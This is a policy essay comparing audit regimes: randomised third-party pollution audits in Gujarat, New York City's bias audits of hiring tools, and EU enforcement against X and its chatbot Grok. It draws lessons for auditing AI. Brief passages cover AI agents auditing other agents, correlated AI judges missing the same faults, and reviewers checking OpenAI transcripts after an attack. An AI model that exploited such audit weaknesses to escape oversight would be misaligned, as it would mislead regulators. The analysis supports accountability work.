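Across all the pollutants, 44.3% of the repeat readings at control plants were over the limit, but only 15.5% of the auditors' readings were. The difference, about 29 percentage points, is the rate of false passes. This rate was about 80% lower in the treatment group, at roughly five in 100 readings. If auditors never reported a violation that did not exist, these figures imply that they disclosed about a third of the real violations under the ordinary system and more than four-fifths under the new one.

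Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in 2010 worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the researchers paid them than where the plant did. This suggests that the treatment group did not simply attract more honest auditors, and that choosing auditors with a good reputation would not have solved the problem. The evidence is less conclusive than the main result, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared these firms' reports with the repeat checks.

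### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

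The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants polluted less, but most of them still exceeded the limit.

The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the power. For plants less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were. Only the worst polluters therefore faced a serious threat from an accurate report.

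The researchers ran a second experiment alongside the audit trial, described in their report for one of their funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). They hired retired staff of the regulator to inspect a random half of a larger group of plants more often. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and official citations more than doubled, but there was no significant increase in costly penalties or fall in pollution. These results were preliminary, and the estimate does not rule out a modest benefit. However, the extra inspections mostly produced more warning letters, and factory owners seem to have realised this.

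### Which change did the work?

The trial cannot show what each part of the package did on its own, because every treatment plant got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee without doing better work, or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work, even when somebody repeats some of the measurements. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory tests will still be tempted to skip them.

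There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the treatment. Pollution reported in the treatment group had been falling through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, just as pay for accuracy began. The bonus is the most likely reason, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after a recent repeat check at one of their clients, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

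A government that adopts only one of the changes therefore cannot count on the 80% fall in false passes. Gujarat's later experience illustrates the risk. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the four economists' research centre. Seven years later, *Other important issues*, by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits public bodies, reviewed the audit reports of 26 industrial plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six reports calculated the total amount of air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those got it wrong. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections. The regulator had not asked the auditors for the missing data, and the public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that "the very purpose" of the scheme "is defeated".

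The state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not total emissions, which fairly answers one of these complaints. CAG's sample also included power stations and refineries, whereas the trial covered smaller plants. CAG compared documents and did not measure pollution again, so its review can't show whether auditors had gone back to inventing figures. But the regulator was still accepting incomplete reports after it had stopped plants from choosing their auditors.

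### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from pollution in at least two relevant ways. Pollution has a numerical limit, and measuring it a second time is cheap. Repeat checks cost about $180 per plant per year, according to the report for the funder. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between their readings meant that the auditor was wrong.

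Many claims about AI safety have no set limit to be checked against and can't be cheaply measured a second time. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards keep the risk of losing control of a model acceptably low. That risk has no agreed unit, and two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about it. Paying one evaluator according to how closely their result matched the other's would mostly reward agreement. The second evaluator would also need the same access as the first, and to the same version of the model.

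A second team can check some parts of an AI audit, much as it could check a smoke measurement. It can rerun a test on a fixed version of a model and compare the scores, or check whether records are complete, as the METR and Redwood reviewers did with OpenAI's transcripts. Regulators who want to copy Gujarat's approach could start with claims that can be checked in these ways.

Gujarat also had a larger market, with dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas a random draw for a frontier developer might be among three or four teams. A new auditor would also need months to understand the company. Where auditors need time to learn a company, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

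Someone also has to assign the auditors, hold the money and send in the second team. The closest proposal for AI is the audit oversight board that Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, suggested in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) explains that the board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. A national incident reporting system would help decide what to audit first, and a regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, would get certified auditors the data they need. Raji had in mind journalists, academics and civil society groups that have no contract with the company, which removes the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat but leaves open who would pay for the work. Besides certifying auditors, the board would need the money and legal power to repeat some of their audits, because the auditors who invented readings in Gujarat were certified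 too.

### Grading the independence of an AI audit

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales. They use "substrate" to mean the technology a system depends on, including its underlying model, tools and hosting. The substrate matters because auditors increasingly use AI agents of their own.

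| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two sides share | What evidence the auditor uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different versions of a model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different models, vendors and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes show |
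| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components | Records from secure hardware that proves which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would still score 0 if it used the audited company's model to read the agent's account of itself.

The scale for shared technology rests on the idea that similar models miss the same things. If *n* AI auditors make mistakes with a correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent ones:

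n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. The AI analysis in the Hugging Face review would score badly on independence because it relied on an OpenAI model.

The proposal covers the best-known part of the Gujarat reform. An auditor under the ordinary system or an Illinois auditor would get a 2 for control, while the treatment group's auditors would get a 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that auditors of that kind "barely exist" for AI. But a 3 does not require random assignment or a fee that covers the work, and none of the scales includes points for paying auditors according to their accuracy.

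The protocol only partly provides for repeat checks. It lets an outsider re-examine a sample of the records and rerun a sample of the tests, and it calls for the auditor's error rates if someone has measured them, but none of this affects the grade. The evidence scale measures how easily the audited side could have tampered with the records, whereas in Gujarat the auditors made up the numbers. Tamper-proof logs don't help if the auditor doesn't read them, so an audit could get the top grade on all three scales even if nobody had ever checked the auditor's work.

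Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how many faults different audits would catch, using assumed values rather than measurements. They assume that an auditor paid by the company will report 90% of the faults it catches. If it scores strongly on the other two scales, such an auditor catches and reports 77.3% of the hardest kinds of fault in their model. Having a third party appoint and pay the auditor raises this only to 85.9%. In Gujarat, auditors who worked for the plants disclosed about a third of the real violations. Replacing the 90% with that share lowers the 77.3% to about 30%, so who pays the auditor would matter far more than it does in their model. The comparison is rough, because many of the Gujarat auditors probably never took the measurements and so had caught nothing to report.

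## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

On 5 July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which requires some employers to have their hiring software audited for bias and to publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The city has no list of the employers that must do an audit, whereas Gujarat's pollution regulator knew which factories had to submit one. When an employer has published nothing, an outsider usually can't tell whether it is breaking the law or was never subject to it.

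### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. Software that scores applicants' CVs is a typical example. To meet this definition, a tool must use machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and the output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

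The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. It applies only when an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If one employer gives the software's score a weight of 30% and work experience 35%, and a competitor with the same software reverses those weights, only the competitor needs an audit.

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee, as the factories did in Gujarat. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law but does not approve auditors, according to its *Automated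 Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The legal duty falls on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from vendors and cannot see how the tools work.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to offer one.

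The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The law does not require employers to act on an audit's results, so an employer that publishes a very poor result owes no fine under it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers claims under them to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

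### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is:

30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

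For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The employer interviews the ten highest scorers, all of whom are men. The published ratio for women would still be 1, the same as for men.

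When a group is small, one applicant's score can also change its ratio substantially. In an example the City of New York uses to illustrate its rules, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Only three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. If one more of the women scored above the median, the ratio would rise to 0.44.

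Auditors may therefore omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's other example, of about 2,600 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American women, so an auditor could leave out the one result that looks bad. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate, from which a reader could calculate the ratio. In the published audits that *Null Compliance* examined, auditors used this exception to omit 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

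Even a reliable ratio only compares outcomes between groups. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group, but its choices would have no relation to who could do the job. Applicants cannot learn from the ratio whether the software misread their CVs, and a ratio of 0.75 for women does not prove that any particular woman would have advanced under a fairer tool. The audit also need not cover age or disability.

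The figures may also cover other employers' applicants, because employers that use the same tool can pool their data for a joint audit. DCWP does not require them to have hired for the same kind of job. A job seeker who would rather have a person read the application may have no bias figures to consult, because employers do not have to publish any for their human reviewers.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

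In October and November 2023, researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute looked for the audits as a job seeker would. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, which consisted mainly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates but also included leading internship providers. They trained 155 students to search each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed, which turned up two more audits.

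They found 18 published audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). The figures were similar among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices. Only 11 employers overall had published both. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates could differ for employers such as shops and warehouses. They also searched within months of the law taking effect. By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 116 public audits, still few for a city of New York's size.

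Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so the numbers are not proof of widespread noncompliance, even though they look like it. If only 20 did, 18 audits would mean a high rate of compliance. If 200 did, more than 90% of them had published nothing that a student could find. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation unless the investigator knows that the law applies.

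An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or paid for one and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, since the definition is narrow, but outsiders cannot check because employers do not have to declare which tools they use or justify an exemption. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law, which made it look the same to outsiders as a company that was ignoring the law.

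There is some evidence that employers hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search. The researchers could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

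Employers have a financial reason to withhold unfavorable audits. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings to make factories look cleaner, but a New York employer can make its hiring tools look fairer by publishing only the favorable audits, even if every audit is accurate.

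### What the state's auditors found

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had relied mostly on complaints, and it received hardly any. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted article on a local news site, puts the total at two. Mayuga (2025), DCWP's commissioner, similarly told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received "a significant number" of complaints, but gave no figure.

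The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public information line, and posing as people with complaints about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Neither account gives the number of test calls, so the percentage may rest on a small sample.

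Even an applicant who reached the right office might have had little information to give. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, details of the job, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. If an employer has published no audit and sent no notice, applicants will rarely know that software scored their applications, let alone what it was called. The complaints system is therefore least effective against employers that disclose little.

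DCWP carried out one review of its own, covering 32 companies, and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but had not used it, and had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

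The 17 potential violations show that DCWP read the audits much less thoroughly than the state did. They do not show that more than half of the companies broke the law, because no tribunal has ruled on them and one company may account for several. A bigger problem is that DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed the companies because they had already published audits. The review could therefore find faults in published audits, but not employers that had published nothing.

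The sources disagree on whether DCWP could have done more. *Null Compliance* argues that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The law's text favours the Comptroller's reading, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and does not require a complaint first. However, it does not spell out any special powers to inspect an employer's software.

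### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells advice on complying with the law, report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCWP promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, closer reviews of bias audits, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

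The department refused to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to investigate fully all the potential violations that the state had identified, though it said it might look at some. These refusals undermine its claim about the lack of evidence. It receives few complaints, misses most of the problems in the audits it reads and does not look for employers that publish no audits, so it would see little evidence of violations even if there were many.

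The complaint about resources is fairer. Mayuga had told the council that DCWP was not an expert on AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. The law gave a technical job to an agency that mostly polices shops and employers, and the agency responded with what Mayuga called an "education-first approach".

Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that it now has a research and analytics division for complex investigations. DCWP (2026) told a budget hearing that it had begun the year with a "compliance blitz", sending notices to various industries about their legal obligations.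 The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before a council hearing on AI in October.

These are signs that the department is more active, but not yet evidence that it is enforcing Local Law 144 better. In August 2026, DCWP's web page for reporting violations, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

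A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP. The office's duties would include running an online complaints portal and recommending enforcement action (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026). The bill went to a council committee. A portal would spare people the misdirected phone calls, but it would help only those who already suspected that a tool had assessed them.

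To find the others, the city needs to know who uses these tools. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result, and that employers file their audits in one public register. The first change would remove the easiest way out of the law, but it would also cover employers that hardly rely on the score. Illinois's SB 315 largely avoids the problem for frontier developers, because computing power and revenue determine which companies need an audit. A register in New York would work better if employers that claimed an exemption also had to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why the law did not apply, so that a false claim would at least leave a record.

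DCWP may be able to start requesting information from companies without new legislation, because its commissioner can issue subpoenas. WilmerHale is already advising companies to draw up an inventory of their automated hiring tools, which an investigator would probably want to see first.

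## The European Commission's powers over X and its chatbot Grok

New York's consumer agency waited for complaints and did not know which employers used the tools it was supposed to police. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is much better placed to oversee the social network X. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission decides which platforms must follow the strictest rules and can demand their internal records without asking a court.

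In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It based the fine largely on evidence that an outsider could have collected. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, which had been producing sexualised images of real people, including children. The Grok case is still open and will be a harder test of the Commission's powers, because it depends on what X did internally before it released the chatbot's features.

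### What regulators and researchers can demand

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. It must then reduce those risks and keep the documents behind its assessment. The act provides several ways to check:

- requests for information, either simple or by formal decision (Article 67);
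- interviews with anyone who agrees to one (Article 68);
- inspections, in which officials can enter a company's offices, copy records and ask staff to explain its algorithms (Article 69);
- orders to open up databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep documents (Article 72);
- a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for (Article 37);
- access to data for outside researchers (Article 40).

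A platform can ignore a simple request without being fined, but it can be fined up to 1% of its yearly income or worldwide turnover for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. It must answer a formal decision. A company that breaks the act's main duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and if it then disobeys the Commission's decision, it can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

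Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read, in a form they can analyse in bulk. To get unpublished data, they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the act, which vets them and then requests the data from the platform. The second route opened only in October 2025. The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable data access vetted researchers* (2026). X's fine concerned the first route, for public data.

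### The €120 million decision

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X €45 million for selling "verified" checkmarks to subscribers without properly confirming who they were, €35 million for a deficient public database of advertisements, and €40 million for denying researchers access to public data. All three breaches began on 28 August 2023, when the rules first applied to X, and the Commission found they were still going on 27 months later.

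Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, summarises the findings on researcher access. For the first few months, X had no application process for researchers, only a commercial service costing up to $5,000 and an unpublicised email address. It approved nobody before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. Approved researchers could collect a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme allowed. X's terms also banned scraping (using software to collect data directly from web pages).

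The reasons X gave for rejecting applicants are better evidence of a breach than a high rejection rate, which could result from many applicants being ineligible. X rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although their projects dealt with risks inside it. It rejected others on the grounds that their research had nothing to do with systemic risk, when it apparently did.

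X argued that it had struck a reasonable balance when the Commission had not issued detailed rules, that it had replied to applicants quickly, and that it had good reasons to forbid indiscriminate scraping. The Commission rejected these arguments. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, refuse people because of their location or affiliation, or ban scraping by contract. The fine did not change X's behaviour at once. NetLab UFRJ, which assesses platforms' data access in Brazil, the EU and the UK, reports in *X/Twitter* that it applied under the DSA in October 2025. X gave it a final refusal in December, the month of the fine, without further justification.

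### How the Commission proved its case

The decision lists six requests for information between October 2023 and June 2025, all of the simple kind. Officials also interviewed outside experts and tested X's tools themselves. They found that the advertising database made users wait 200 seconds for every report, even an empty one. When they bypassed the delay, the reports arrived in 15 seconds without errors.

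A French researcher had recorded 31,362 advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France. In a random sample of 250 of these advertisements, only 58% were in the database. Fabbri points out that researchers with no confidential information could in principle have reached most of the Commission's conclusions. This made the case easier to defend, but the case therefore provides little evidence of how well the Commission can extract records from an unwilling company.

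X did withhold some of the financial information the Commission asked for. The maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole business, which the Commission took to include every company that Elon Musk ultimately controls. When it asked for that figure, X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings, one of the platform's parent companies. The Commission imposed the three fines anyway, reasoning that together they came to less than 6% of even this smaller amount. That amount is blacked out in the released copy of the decision, so readers cannot tell how much larger the fine could have been.

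### X's appeal and its promises

X.AI Holdings, the company at the top of the corporate chain, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight arguments. The company denies that the Commission can hold it liable for the platform simply because Musk controls both, and says it never had full access to the evidence. It also argues that the Commission read the article on researchers too broadly and fined the company for a period before the company existed. The court has not ruled. Until it does, the companies must either pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee.

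X has promised changes while the appeal continues. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026), X will improve the advertising database, give eligible researchers public data for free, process their applications faster, and stop forbidding them to scrape. X has six months to make these changes. An outside auditor will then check them, and X must carry out any recommendations in full.

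The European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators sit, had advised in June that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, argue that the plan covers who gets access but hardly addresses what data they will get. X has to provide "appropriate volumes of data", a phrase nobody has defined, and it has not promised to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means.

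Their tests of other platforms give them grounds for concern. They recorded the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to controlled accounts during two elections, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the official research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts shown to the accounts. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a browser. The same method would suit the coming audit of X, although these figures do not describe X, whose new arrangements are not finished. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack similarly compared two records of the same activity to find what OpenAI had left out. An auditor who only confirmed that X had an application form and charged no fee would miss such omissions.

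### What X's auditors found

FTI Consulting carried out X's first yearly audit under the DSA from March to August 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compared the first 19 audits and found that FTI was the only auditor to give a platform negative opinions on how it assessed and reduced systemic risks. FTI said X had not properly examined how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its data practices but did not produce it. FTI also could not verify that X had created or kept the documents supporting its risk assessment.

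The DSA lets a platform decline an auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons. X declined these, saying the Commission was investigating the same issues and might disagree with FTI. It then hired another firm, BDO, for the 2025 audit. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold their opinion on any duty the Commission is investigating, and BDO did so. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

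X replaced the firm that had criticised it with one whose policy was predictable, and the new auditor gave no opinion on the issues that most concerned the regulator. The effect resembles what the Gujarat trial prevented by stopping factories from choosing their auditors. X may have had other reasons for changing firms, and auditing rules elsewhere often encourage rotation.

Not every DSA audit is lenient. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 platforms that received at least one negative opinion in the second year, when the audits covered 23 services. Albert complains only that auditors have been generous on systemic risk, where the law gives few benchmarks and they mostly checked whether the platform had the right procedures and paperwork.

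In its decision on X, the Commission disregarded FTI's positive conclusion about X's advertising database but could use the evidence behind it, because FTI had written down its tests. X had pointed to the conclusion, and the Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value". It quoted FTI's notes that the database's interface for automated searches had failed during testing and that its output was too complicated for an average user. FTI was stricter on systemic risk, but those criticisms belong to the investigation that is still open, and the Commission has not made clear what weight it gives them.

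### The Grok investigation

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, including by undressing them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 23,000 of the resulting images showed child sexual abuse.

On 8 January 2026 a Commission spokesperson announced that X had to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms. Like the attorneys general's demand to OpenAI, it does not require the company to hand over any documents, but the Commission can then request them, carry out an inspection and impose a fine under its own authority.

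The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions, whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it wrote a special risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before deployment. The DSA requires this for any function likely to have a critical impact on a platform's risks. At the same time, the Commission extended the investigation of X's recommender system that it had begun in December 2023.

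A regulator that can demand records is well placed to settle the question about the special assessment. In New York, a missing bias audit might mean only that the law did not apply to the employer. X, however, certainly falls under the DSA, so the absence of a report would itself be a breach if Grok's functions were likely to have a critical impact, though X could dispute whether they were.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three published yearly risk assessments mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. X's *DSA Risk Assessment summary report* (2025) covers the year to June 2025, before the scandal, but Grok was already part of the platform by then. Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok was either part of X's service or connected to it closely enough to need assessment. One of the reports classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If platforms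 can decide which of their products to leave out, the yearly assessments will be least informative about new ones.

The Commission had already asked X about the risks of content made by generative AI on 14 March 2024, and X answered in April. The decision on the fine mentions this exchange but does not describe X's answer or indicate whether Grok came up. If Grok did come up, the Commission has had X's own account for more than two years and can compare it with the internal documents from the same period.

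Vergnolle's article, published on 3 December 2026, still treats the outcome as undecided. The announced retention period ends on 31 December, so the Commission will need to extend it or have collected what it needs by then. A European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the week the article was published. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help much if the authorities don't enforce the existing rules vigorously.

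Grok is subject to the DSA because it operates inside X. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has now designated ChatGPT as a large service in its own right. OpenAI will therefore have less room than X to argue that its chatbot falls outside the risk assessment and the audit.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies directly to AI systems and models, whether or not they are part of a large platform. The vendor of a high-risk system must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and so must organisations that use the system (Article 26). The vendor must also give an authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request (Article 21).

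Article 74 goes further by letting national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, see a vendor's full documentation and the datasets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have found checks based on the data and documents insufficient. In the invented case of Marta's loan, an authority could examine the vendor's test data for a gap between districts. Marta could not use this power herself and would have to rely on the personal right to an explanation, which the EU's highest court interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

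None of this will help soon, because the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including the logging rules, to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an authority that can inspect a system for compliance has few requirements to enforce.

The powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind Grok and ChatGPT, became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation developers must keep on these models and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3%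 of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This combination would have been valuable after the attack on Hugging Face, when the outside reviewers could read the agents' transcripts but not question the main model. However, the AI Office might have had trouble using its powers over that model, because the act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market and OpenAI had not released it. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

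It is not publicly clear whether the AI Office has used either power. Article 91 does not oblige it to announce a request for documents, and confidentiality rules protect much of what it receives.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint is that the Commission is slow. It opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 and took almost two years to impose the fine. Part of that time was spent giving X a chance to defend itself, and the Commission twice extended the deadline for a reply, eventually to 26 September 2024. But it then took another 14 months to decide, although X had asked for prompt feedback in February 2025. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would arrive in early 2028. Later cases may go faster because the first had to settle basic questions, such as which companies count as the provider of X, although the General Court could reopen those questions. The DSA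 also allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases.

Political pressure makes delay more tempting for the Commission. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesperson replied that it was the EU's "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens and that the Commission would defend its case in court. Some European critics still think the Commission has been timid. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA showed teeth against X* warned in March that X had no reason to fear the DSA while the Commission was afraid to enforce it. Chen (2026), in *Backlash isn't failure*, takes the dispute as a sign that accountability has reached the right target, and calls for more independent auditing capacity.

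Opposition to a penalty does not show that the penalty was justified or effective. The Commission's record partly supports each side. It fined X and has defended the fine. But it began with transparency rules, where the evidence was simple, and has still not decided the older, more contentious case about systemic risk. No published evidence shows that American pressure caused the delay, and the difficulty of the questions could also explain it.

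Companies object that regulators and researchers may expose trade secrets. This is a weak argument against letting a regulator read documents in confidence. It is not much stronger against sharing public posts, because, as Bekavac and Palmieri point out, X was selling similar access to commercial customers. Confidentiality has also restricted X's own access to evidence. The Commission let X's outside advisers see its complete file for five working days in a supervised room, and it refused most of their requests for copies to use elsewhere. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, expect judges to examine these restrictions.

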